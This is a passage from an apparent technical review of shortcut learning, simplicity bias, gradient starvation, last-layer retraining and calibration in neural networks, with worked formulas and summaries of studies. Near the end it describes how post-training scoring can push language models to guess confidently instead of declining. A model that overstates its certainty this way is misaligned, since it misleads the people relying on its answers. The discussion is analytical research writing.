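For comparison, the researchers trained a small network on each participant's exact sequence of bugs. With the random mixture, the networks passed 60% accuracy on rule bugs after a median of 48 attempts and on exceptions after 144. Five of the 63 networks never reached 60% on exceptions. The researchers chose the learning rate and noise level to match human accuracy, so the resemblance is partly built in, but they did not program in a preference for the simple rule.

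The order of the examples affected how many people got past the rule. The simple-to-complex group began with only rule bugs and saw more exceptions in each later block, while the complex-to-simple group saw the reverse. Both groups saw each bug equally often overall. In the final test, 65.3% of the simple-to-complex group used the full strategy, compared with 44.4% of the group that saw the bugs in random order and 19.4% of the complex-to-simple group. The corresponding figures for the networks were 51.4%, 41.3% and 29.2%.

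Rubruck and colleagues propose that early learning compresses a network's internal representation of the bugs until it contains little besides the rule's feature, and that exceptions introduced gradually restore the rest. In a follow-up with 1,027 people, some first practised a one-feature rule on different bugs, while others practised a rule that depended on two features together. Introducing exceptions gradually raised the share of people using the full strategy in the last training block from 41.7% to 78.8% after one-feature practice, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after two-feature practice. The gain was larger after one-feature practice, as the theory predicts, since those people had more to unlearn.

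### How many examples the switch takes

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the switch from a simple rule to a complex one by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the inputs. The sender can first send a prediction rule and then the information the receiver needs to correct its predictions. A complex rule takes more bits to send but leaves fewer corrections. According to the minimum description length principle, the best rule is the one that needs the fewest bits in total, and Marty and colleagues propose that trained networks behave roughly as if they chose it.

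For a rule p and N training examples, leaving out a term that is the same for every rule, the expected total is:

cost(p) = L(p) + N · D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. D(p) is its excess loss, the average number of bits per example by which its log loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the data. Write s for a simple rule and c for a more complex and more accurate one. They cost the same when:

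L(s) + N · D(s) = L(c) + N · D(c)

Collecting the terms with N gives the crossover:

N* = (L(c) − L(s)) / (D(s) − D(c))

The crossover point is the complexity gap divided by the gap in excess loss. For example, if the simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess loss of 0.25 bits, and the complex rule takes 2,000 bits and has an excess loss of 0.05 bits, the crossover is at 1,900 / 0.2 = 9,500 examples.

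| Training examples | Total cost of simple rule | Total cost of complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 bits | 2,050 bits |
| 9,500 | 2,475 bits | 2,475 bits |
| 100,000 | 25,100 bits | 7,000 bits |

If the two rules have equal excess losses, there is no crossover, and the simple rule stays 1,900 bits cheaper however large the dataset grows. On this account, more examples from the same distribution will not move a network away from a proxy that predicts the training labels as well as the target concept does. (Whether a simple feature can also keep a network from learning a hard feature that predicts better is a separate question about how training proceeds.)

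The formula also implies that a learner of this kind falls back on the proxy only if the dataset is large enough. In the running example, the proxy guess saves about 0.0029 bits per change relative to the constant guess. If describing the proxy takes 20 bits more than describing the constant, which is enough to pick one rule out of a million, the crossover is at about 7,000 changes, so the dataset of 10,000 is large enough. If the proxy takes 100 bits more, the crossover is at about 35,000, and the learner would still make the constant guess after 10,000 changes, even though it could represent the proxy.

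Moving from the proxy to "important" could take far more data. A perfect classifier would save 0.0095 more bits per change than the proxy. If the full concept took a million more bits to describe than the proxy (an arbitrary figure), the switch would take about 105 million labelled changes.

These description lengths depend on the learner, because a network that already contains useful features needs fewer bits to specify a rule that uses them. Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pretraining a network on a large body of general data reduces the bits needed to specify complex features, so the network can use them after fewer examples.

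To estimate L(p), they train a network on a few examples, score its predictions on the next batch, add that batch to the training set and train again. At first the loss is well above its final level. The estimated description length is the sum, over all the examples, of the loss above that final level. In practice, a simple rule is therefore one that the network can learn from few examples.

### A test on coloured digits

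The experiments used images of handwritten digits from two environments, and the task was to decide whether each digit was at least 5. In one environment, colour followed the label, so red digits were usually 5 or higher and green ones lower. In the other, the colours were swapped.

In the first scenario, a quarter of the images came from the environment with swapped colours, and the labels contained no errors. Colour alone therefore predicted the correct label for 75% of the images, while shape could predict it for all of them. A colour rule with this accuracy has an excess loss of about 0.81 bits per image. By the formula, the switch to shape should come 1,000 images later for every 810 additional bits needed to describe shape compared with colour.

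Marty and colleagues trained small networks to convergence on datasets of different sizes. To find out which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. The networks relied on colour when the dataset was small and on shape when it was larger, switching at about the size the theory predicted.

The researchers then varied how well each feature predicted the label and how complex it was. Making colour less reliable made the network switch earlier, because a worse proxy adds more to the description length with each example. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, and most observed points were close to the predicted ones. The predictions relied partly on measurement, since each description length came from training the same kind of network on a single feature. The experiments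 therefore show that how fast a network learns each feature in isolation predicts which one it will use when both are present.

### When more data favours the unreliable feature

In the second scenario, more data eventually made the networks less robust. Half of the images came from each environment, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also reversed 15% of the labels at random, so a classifier that used only shape could reach at most 85% accuracy. Colour predicted every recorded label, including the reversed ones, but only in combination with the environment.

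Each image had a watermark, a small pattern of pixels on its right-hand edge, that identified the environment. Each environment had 50 possible patterns, so a network had to memorise 100 in total. It could then combine the watermark with the colour to predict even the mistaken labels. This would fail on images from a new environment with unfamiliar patterns.

As the theory predicted, the networks relied on shape when the dataset was of intermediate size and switched to the watermark once they had enough examples to make memorising it worthwhile. This second switch came later when there were more patterns and earlier when the labels for shape were less reliable. If a dataset contains both a simple shortcut and a complex one, the theory implies that the network uses the simple shortcut when the dataset is small, the robust feature at intermediate sizes, and the complex shortcut when the dataset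 is large.

Even with a lot of data, a network may not learn the target concept, because it moves towards whatever best predicts the recorded labels. If the person labelling changes in the running example made consistent mistakes that depended on some obscure detail, a classifier trained on a large enough dataset would predict the labels better by learning that detail.

Marty and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their candidate rules use separate sets of features, some of which predict the label perfectly, whereas real tasks usually have many partly informative features that interact. On such tasks, a network may blend features instead of switching between them. Even in these experiments, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt change. The estimates of description length are also noisy and require so much repeated training that the researchers used only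 small images and networks with two hidden layers.

### Availability against predictive power

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. Available features include those that fill much of an image, such as the background.

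To vary predictiveness and scale independently, the researchers generated data from two numerical features. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was no more predictive but had a larger scale in the input. The researchers compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier, which also makes some use of it. When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the shortcut. When the shortcut was only 85% predictive but had 64 times the scale of the core, the networks still relied on it more than the optimal classifier did. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the shortcut, while linear ones had little or none.

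For very wide networks with one layer of hidden units, the researchers derived an approximate rule for the trade-off. Let a be the scale of a feature and μ the distance from its average value in one class to the midpoint between the two classes, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when:

a₁ · μ₁ > a₂ · μ₂

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and 85% to about 1.04. By this rule, the bias favors the less predictive feature once its scale is about 1.24 times that of the other feature. But the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the researchers' sensitivity measure, so the rule gives the direction of the bias and little information about its strength.

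The effect also appeared in photographs. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to distinguish land birds from water birds, which are shown against backgrounds of land or water. As the researchers made the background more predictive of the label, the networks' accuracy fell on images where the bird and background did not match. It fell much further than the optimal classifier's would have, although the bird remained 99% predictive. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background and removing the background's colour each reduced the effect.

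A network may thus rely on an easily extracted proxy even when a more predictive one is present. But Hermann and colleagues mainly measured which feature the networks relied on, not how well they predicted. In the compression account, an easily extracted feature has a short description, but with enough data the network should eventually rely on a more predictive one. The synthetic experiments did not test this because they used a fixed 3,200 training examples.

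Availability may be hard to separate from predictivity in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label. When a dataset contained several shortcuts, the measure could miss one that the network learned after another.

### Staircases, where a simple part leads to the complex whole

Learning a simple component first can make a complex target much easier to reach. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two targets that depend on the same ten inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. The first target is the product of all ten, x₁x₂···x₁₀. The second is a "staircase" that ends in the same product:

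x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂···x₁₀

When the target is the product alone and the inputs are random, knowing nine of the ten inputs leaves the answer equally likely to be +1 or −1, so a learner has no simpler correlated feature to start from. In the staircase, x₁ alone explains part of the target. Once the network has found x₁, it needs to find only one more input to learn the term x₁x₂, and so on up to the full product.

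The researchers hid the ten relevant inputs among 30 and trained the same five-layer network on each target with the same settings. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order, but made no progress on the lone product. The researchers also proved that networks can learn staircase functions in a practical amount of time with a modified procedure that trains one layer at a time.

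Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, quantify the benefit. They define a target's leap as the largest number of new inputs the network must find at once if it learns the target's terms in the best order. For a leap of k among d inputs, they conjecture that training takes on the order of d^(k−1) steps, or about d steps if k is 1. They prove a version of this for some targets and two-layer networks, again with modified training.

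With 100 inputs, a target that is just the product of six of them has a leap of 6 and should take on the order of 100⁵ (ten billion) steps to learn. Adding the product of the first three of those inputs to the target reduces the leap to 3 and the number of steps to about 10,000. A full staircase should take about 100 steps. These figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

After a network learns one term of the target, the training loss can stay flat for a long time before the network learns the next. In a simulation with 100 inputs and a target whose terms contained one, five, nine and fourteen of those inputs, the loss fell in separate drops with long plateaus between them. A network on such a plateau looks as if it has stopped at the simple rule, although further training would take it beyond that rule.

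The bug task is also a staircase if each feature takes the values +1 and −1. Its terms are the rule's feature alone, that feature multiplied by each of the other two, and the product of all three. The simple feature helps in this way only if it is part of the target. "Big" would help if importance consisted partly of size and other conditions determined which big changes matter. A proxy that only correlates with the target doesn't help in this way. For example, knowing a digit's colour does not help a network work out its shape.

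## Does a simple feature stop the hard one from being learned?

A simple feature can stop a network from learning a harder one, mainly when the simple feature predicts the training labels perfectly or when the network can memorise the cases that feature gets wrong. According to the fallback argument, a classifier should score at least as well as a guess based on the simple feature. That score could also be the most it achieves, if learning the simple feature keeps the network from learning a harder one that predicts better.

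A network may ignore a hard feature because of suppression, delay or disuse. In suppression, the simple feature keeps the network from representing the hard one at all. In delay, the network would learn the hard feature with more training. In disuse, the network already represents the hard feature but gives it little weight in the output.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on artificial data with 50 numerical inputs. The first input separated the two classes at a single threshold. Each of the other 49 also determined the class, but the classes alternated across five intervals, so a classifier using any one of them needed four thresholds.

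The researchers randomised some inputs in the test data to find out which ones a trained network used. When they randomised the simple input, the network's accuracy fell to chance. When they randomised all 49 slab inputs at once, neither its accuracy nor its confidence changed. Without the simple input, the same kinds of network learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples. Even with 249 slab inputs, networks used only the simple one.

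The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, so that one class showed a zero above a car and the other showed a one above a truck. Four standard image networks classified by the digit alone, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the photographs.

None of this counts against the fallback argument, because the proxy predicted every label and the networks had almost nothing to gain by learning anything else. Another experiment poses more of a problem for it. The researchers blurred the simple input so that it was uninformative for 10% of examples, which limits a classifier that uses it alone to 95% accuracy. The slab inputs, now with seven intervals, still predicted every label. The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples and still relied only on the simple input, even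 after a search over four training settings. Without that input they reached 100%, so having the proxy lowered their accuracy by more than five percentage points.

The same networks scored 98.4% to 99.9% on their training examples, which is higher than they could have scored using the simple input alone. They had presumably memorised many of the ambiguous examples, so learning the slabs would have reduced their training error only slightly.

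Shah and colleagues also proved that, on a reduced version of the data with three slabs, networks with one hidden layer rely more on the simple input than on the slab input. If one class sits at 0 on the slab input and the other at −1 and +1, a larger weight on that input helps with the examples at +1 and hurts with those at −1, so their effects roughly cancel. For the simple input, every example pushes the weight in the same direction. According to the analysis of this proof in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), the gradients for the simple feature grow steadily while those for the slab feature fluctuate.

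*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to a much broader family of datasets. In these datasets, the input features are independent of each other within each class, and exactly one of them separates the classes at a single threshold. The proof covers infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and assumes that training converges.

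### Easy but less reliable features

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, varied how well an easy feature predicted the label, while a hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples throughout. Each example had 32 binary inputs, half encoding the easy feature and half the hard one. A single layer can compute the easy feature. The hard feature depended on whether two inputs were equal, so neither input was informative alone.

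When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the networks relied mainly on it. An optimal classifier would have followed the hard feature whenever the two disagreed, because the hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The hard feature also became difficult to find inside the network. Hermann and Lampinen trained a second, small network on 2,048 examples to read it from the last hidden layer. This did little better than a linear readout, which suggests that the hard feature had been suppressed.

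When the easy feature matched the label only 65% of the time, it mostly delayed learning of the hard feature. Even before training, a readout could recover the easy feature with about 75% accuracy. The network's use of it rose sharply at first, then declined as the network learned the hard feature. But the network still followed the hard feature less than 80% of the time, even though 90% accuracy was available. These networks had only 256 training examples, so a larger dataset might have changed the point at which they switched.

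In another experiment, the images combined a shape, a colour and a texture, and shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly. After training, the image network AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly, but shape was harder to read from two of its layers than from the same layers of an untrained network.

### Gradient starvation

One proposed cause is that a learned proxy removes the errors from which the network would learn the hard feature. Consider a network that outputs a probability p for "yes" and trains with log loss. The gradient that one example contributes for a parameter θ is, up to a constant:

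(p − y) · ∂z/∂θ

Here y is 1 if the right answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and z is the network's raw output before it becomes a probability. The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the effect of the parameter on the output. Learning then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start, p is about 0.5 for every example, so each prediction error has a size of about 0.5.
2. The parameters for the simple feature improve fastest, because nearly all examples favour the same change.
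3. Once the simple feature gives an example's right answer a probability of 99%, the error on that example is 0.01.
4. This smaller error also multiplies the gradient for the parameters that would build the hard feature, so the example now contributes a fiftieth of what it did at first.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in a setting where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it by the outcome of training. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data and z₂* the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if:

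dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Making feature 1 stronger makes the trained network less responsive to feature 2. The paper proves this in a simplified model of very wide networks when the two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled.

The paper trains a network to separate two classes of points in two dimensions. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisers did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large outputs did, because it stops the network from becoming so confident that its errors vanish.

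*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* points out that *Gradient Starvation* does not directly show gradients shrinking during training. It also cites experiments in which optimisers that use no gradients still favoured simple solutions. The proposed reason is that far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complex ones. Gradient starvation may therefore be only one of several causes of the preference for simple solutions.

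It also needs a proxy that predicts well. In the running example, a network that makes the proxy guess gives each important big change a 1% chance of being important, so its prediction error on each is 0.99, compared with 0.999 under the constant guess. Learning the proxy has therefore removed less than 1% of the signal from those ten changes. The shortage of positive examples is more likely than the proxy to keep a network from learning "important" in this dataset.

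### How much an imperfect proxy slows learning

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated the slowdown for two equally common classes. Let λ be the share of examples on which the proxy agrees with the label. A network that has learned the proxy, and nothing else, does best by giving the proxy's answer a probability of λ. Its prediction error is then 1 − λ on the examples where the proxy is right and λ on those where it is wrong, which gives an average of:

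λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without the proxy, the average error would be 1/2. The proxy therefore multiplies the initial gradient for the hard feature by 4λ(1 − λ).

| Proxy agrees with label | Gradient left for the hard feature |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

By this formula, only a perfect proxy stops a network from learning the hard feature. Qiu and colleagues found the same in experiments. They trained small networks on features that were products of several inputs, each +1 or −1, with fewer inputs in the proxy than in the hard feature. Simpler proxies and stronger correlations delayed learning of the hard feature, as did proxies almost as complex as the hard feature. The training time changed little until the correlation passed a threshold, then rose steeply. But even with a 99% correlation, the networks eventually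 learned the hard feature perfectly.

These networks received fresh examples at every step, so they could not memorise the cases that the proxy got wrong. This may explain why they succeeded, while the networks of Shah and colleagues, trained on a fixed set, failed even though their proxy was less reliable. Qiu and colleagues also found that, on limited data, slower learning led to worse final performance. They warn that a small network may never learn the hard feature, because the units that learned the proxy keep representing it, which leaves less capacity for anything else.

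### When a strong shortcut helps

Starvation reduces the total signal and changes which examples it comes from. With a 90% correlation, a network that guesses from the proxy has a prediction error of 0.1 on each example that fits the proxy and 0.9 on each counterexample, so each counterexample has nine times the weight of an example that fits.

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, argue that this can help a network stop relying on the shortcut. In what they call shortcut saturation, the network fits the examples that follow the shortcut so well that their gradients nearly vanish, and the counterexamples then supply most of the remaining gradient. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. A network counted as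 having learned the rule if, at some point in training, it correctly classified all 2,048 test sequences on which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

| Shortcut agrees with label | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 networks | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

At 90%, counterexamples produced about 17 times as much gradient as the other examples in the two-layer networks and about nine times as much in the one-layer networks. Chou and Hoang suggest that a second layer lets a network learn the rule while the first layer still computes the shortcut.

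The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and the benefit of depth did not appear on every task. On a variant that used remainders after division by three, a one-layer network did better than any two-layer one. Some networks also learned the rule and later lost it. Another possible explanation is that the shortcut served as the first step of a staircase like those in the previous section, since whether the largest number is odd helps determine whether the sum is odd. If so, the result may not extend to proxies that merely correlate with the target.

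### Features that are present but unused

In the Waterbirds dataset from the previous section, the background (land or water) matches the type of bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images, so a classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of them.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it on these images. With the groups weighted as in the training data, its accuracy was 98.1%, higher than the proxy's. But its accuracy on the subgroup where it did worst (its worst-group accuracy) was only 74.9%.

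The network had nevertheless learned to recognise the birds. In a related test, the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, and worst-group accuracy rose to about 94%, even for a network whose training images contained no mismatches. That network had scored 38.4% on the worst group with ordinary backgrounds. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

The final layer of such a network is a linear classifier whose inputs are the features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and replaced the final one with a new layer trained on a small dataset in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. They did the same for datasets of celebrity photographs (CelebA), sentence pairs (MultiNLI) and online comments (CivilComments).

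| Dataset | Target concept | Proxy | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

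Worst-group accuracy rose on all four, by 18 percentage points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. Much of the problem therefore lay in the final weights. Average accuracy fell each time because the proxy is informative in the original mix of cases, so using it lowers the training loss.

The bird features might have come from ImageNet instead of from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a zero or a one in the top half as the proxy. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. A new final layer could still recover the hard feature under either of two conditions:

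- The correlation was imperfect. With a digit that agreed with the label 95% or 99% of the time, the new layer did almost as well as a network trained on the hard half alone.
- The gap in complexity was smaller. If the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing instead of a car or truck, recovery worked well even with a perfect correlation.

Shah and colleagues' stacked images met neither condition. Hermann and Lampinen's binary data are an exception to the pattern, because the hard feature became unreadable even though the easy one matched the label only 80% of the time. Memorisation may again be the reason, since there were only 256 training examples.

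Qiu and colleagues offer an explanation for why retraining works. In their networks, one group of units learned the proxy and a largely separate group learned the hard feature. The new final layer gave less weight to the group that had learned the proxy.

### What a new last layer can miss

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, found a case where retraining the last layer recovered only part of the hard feature. Each image combined a photograph with a digit, and the task was to identify the photograph as a car, truck, cat or dog. The digit narrowed down the answer. The digit 1, for example, appeared only with cars and cats during training.

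When Du then paired any digit with any photograph, the network classified 99% of the dogs that came with a 1 as cats. Its overall accuracy was 49%, but it distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time. It had learned the part of the hard feature that the digit did not determine, and little of the rest. Replacing the last layer raised accuracy to 68%, compared with 88% for a network trained on the photographs alone.

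Du suggests that the missing information may have been lost in the intermediate layers. But earlier layers may hold information that never reaches the last one, in which case retraining only the last layer underestimates what the network has learned. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) similarly say of their own tests that a network's failure to use a feature does not prove the information is absent, because a different readout might recover it.

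Some evidence suggests that information about the hard feature fades during training. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) paired each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories with its own digit. They trained a network on these pairs and, at intervals, fitted a new readout to its last-layer features to classify the photographs. The readout's accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% when the network was trained the same way on plain photographs. Between the 64th and 256th passes through the data, accuracy on the paired data fell by eight percentage points if the readout carried a small penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy held steady but the readout's weights became much larger, so the information was apparently still there but much fainter.

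A successful readout can also mislead, because the feature may have been readable before training. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour, shape and texture from untrained networks well above chance. To show that training taught the network a feature, a researcher has to compare readouts from before and after training.

### Telling suppression, delay and disuse apart

A first check is to train the same network without the proxy. If it still fails to learn the hard feature, the proxy did not cause the failure. Zhang and Liu give an example with many irrelevant inputs and no proxy. On the hardest cases, all 20 optimiser configurations they tried stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance. When they fixed the first-layer weights on the irrelevant inputs at their starting values, accuracy with three of the optimisers rose to between 68% and 71%. Fitting noise had kept the networks from learning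 the rule. The fallback argument concerns targets that a learner cannot fully learn with or without a proxy, and for those, removing the proxy would only lower accuracy.

If the network learns the hard feature when the proxy is absent, more training on fresh examples can show that the proxy only delays this learning. In that case, accuracy on the cases the proxy gets wrong should eventually rise, as it did for Qiu and colleagues. But this may take impractically long, and a long plateau can look the same as suppression. Repeating the old examples is a weaker test, since the network may memorise the exceptions.

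Training a new last layer on balanced data tests whether the network learned the hard feature but underused it. If worst-group accuracy rises well above what the same procedure achieves with an untrained or only pretrained network, then training taught the feature and the original last layer underused it. If accuracy does not rise, the simple feature probably stopped the hard one from being learned, though the hard feature may still be present in an earlier layer.

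This last test requires people to know what the proxy is and to label enough cases where it misleads. In the running example, the rarest of the four groups is important small changes, which make up one in 10,000 changes. Building a balanced set with 100 changes from each group would therefore require labeling about a million changes.

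## When a classifier cannot tell, does it report the base rate?

On cases like those in its training data, a classifier that has learned only the proxy usually outputs something close to the base rate, unless it has overfitted. On unfamiliar inputs, many networks drift towards the constant guess, and some become confidently wrong. The fallback argument requires a classifier that has learned only that a change is big to output 1%, rather than 0.0001% or 60%.

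### How researchers measure calibration

To check calibration, researchers run the classifier on cases it did not train on. They sort its predictions into bins by confidence, the probability it gives to its most likely answer. For each bin, they compare the average confidence with the accuracy, the share of answers that were right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

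The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin m holds n_m of the n predictions, then:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

The table works this out for a hypothetical classifier and 1,000 cases.

| Confidence bin | Cases | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |
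| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 98% | 88% | 10 points | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 9 percentage points. A low ECE does not show that a classifier distinguishes the classes well, since always predicting the base rate gives an ECE of zero.

A classifier with low ECE can also make confident errors within a subgroup. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. A classifier that used only the background and gave every answer a probability of 95% would be almost perfectly calibrated on that mix, but it would be wrong about every mismatched image at 95% confidence. This classifier is guessing from the proxy, so the fallback argument allows confident errors wherever the proxy misleads. Multicalibration rules out wrong averages only in groups that an auditor can recognise from the input. *Harnessing Adversarial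 Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for such errors. The researchers first corrected their classifiers' overall calibration, so that any confident mistakes they found would be systematic.

### Why log loss favours the base rate, and how overfitting undoes it

Suppose a network cannot tell the cases in some group apart, so it has to give them all the same probability p. If a share r of them are positive, the average log loss in the group is:

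−r · log p − (1 − r) · log(1 − p)

When a classifier cannot tell the cases in a group apart, it gives them all the same probability p. Its average loss is lowest when p equals r, the fraction of the group that is positive. Each training case pushes on the output in proportion to its prediction error, and the average error over the group is p − r, so the pushes cancel when p equals r. If 10 of 1,000 big changes are important and the network cannot tell which, p settles at 1% without any separate training to express uncertainty.

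Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that log loss and squared error guarantee calibration only at their minimum and with unlimited data. With limited data, a large network can tell the training cases apart by incidental details. It might memorise the dates of the ten important big changes and move its output to nearly 100% for those ten and nearly 0% for the other 990. The training loss then approaches zero. But the dates don't help predict which new changes are important, so a new important change may also get a probability near 0%.

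An overconfident network can have a higher log loss than always predicting the base rate, even without distribution shift. If two classes are equally common, predicting 50% every time gives a log loss of 1 bit per case. A network that classifies 90% of new cases correctly, but always assigns 99.99% probability to its answer, has a log loss of 1.33 bits per case. If it assigned 90% instead, its log loss would be 0.47 bits.

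The same can happen in the running example. A network that gave a probability of 99% to three of the eleven important changes and one in a million to everything else would make eight mistakes, while the constant guess and the proxy guess each make eleven. Yet its log loss would be about 160 bits, compared with 124 for the constant guess and 95 for the proxy guess.

### Overconfidence in image networks

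In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed that poor calibration was common. Researchers in 2005 had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, Guo and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 4.9% for an old five-layer network and 16.5% for a newer one with 110 layers. Across their image and text datasets, the ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. It rose as networks became deeper or wider, and as the penalty on large weights became weaker.

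Late in one training run, a network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss rose. Its estimates of how likely it was to be right were getting worse even as it classified more images correctly.

A simple correction called temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It divides the network's raw outputs by a number T before they become probabilities. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out cases. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing its top answer. A correction with many more parameters raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out cases.

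Temperature scaling works less well for rare targets, because raising T moves a two-class prediction towards 50%, whatever the base rate. A T of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which turns a prediction of 0.01% into 1% and 1% into about 9%. Platt scaling, an older method, replaces the raw output z with a·z + b and fits a and b on held-out cases. Setting a to zero gives the constant guess, so the fitted version cannot have a higher log loss than the constant guess on those cases. If an engineer knows the proxy and adds it as a further input, the fitted version cannot have a higher log loss than the proxy guess on those cases either.

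Later image models broke the trend towards overconfidence. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families. Two recent families, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, were more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks, and they remained better calibrated after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated but more accurate. More pretraining data made little difference to calibration. One model had an ECE of about 1.8% after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. The overconfidence seen in 2017 therefore came from particular designs and training methods, and is not a necessary result of higher accuracy.

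These figures describe averages over all images, which can hide errors in subgroups like those that Jin and colleagues found.

### Rare targets hide miscalibration

ECE provides very little information about predictions for a target as rare as "important change". Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, each about seven percentage points wide. Predictions of 0.01% and 1% for "important" fall into the same bin, so ECE doesn't measure whether the classifier assigns them to the right changes.

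A classifier could even reverse the proxy guess and still get a perfect ECE. If it gives big changes a 0.02% chance of being important and small ones 0.12%, its average prediction is 0.11%, which equals the share of changes that are important, so its ECE is zero. A classifier that gives every change 0% has an ECE of 0.11 percentage points, lower than that of any uncorrected network Guo and colleagues tested, although its log loss is infinite.

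So a good ECE on common categories is no evidence that a network will output 1% for big changes and 0.01% for small ones. Minderer and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of cases, which separate small probabilities better. The most direct check is to compare the average prediction among big changes with the share of them that are important. This takes many labels because important big changes are rare.

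### Language models that guess

A language model first trains to predict the next token under log loss, which pulls its token probabilities towards the base rate when it cannot tell what comes next. Developers then post-train the model to give answers that people or automatic graders score highly, which can reward different behaviour. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. For a model with a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns none, so the model does best by always answering.

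Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that benchmarks have this flaw and so reinforce overconfidence in post-training. Their own benchmark, made for the testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and lets models decline. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

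incorrect answers / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

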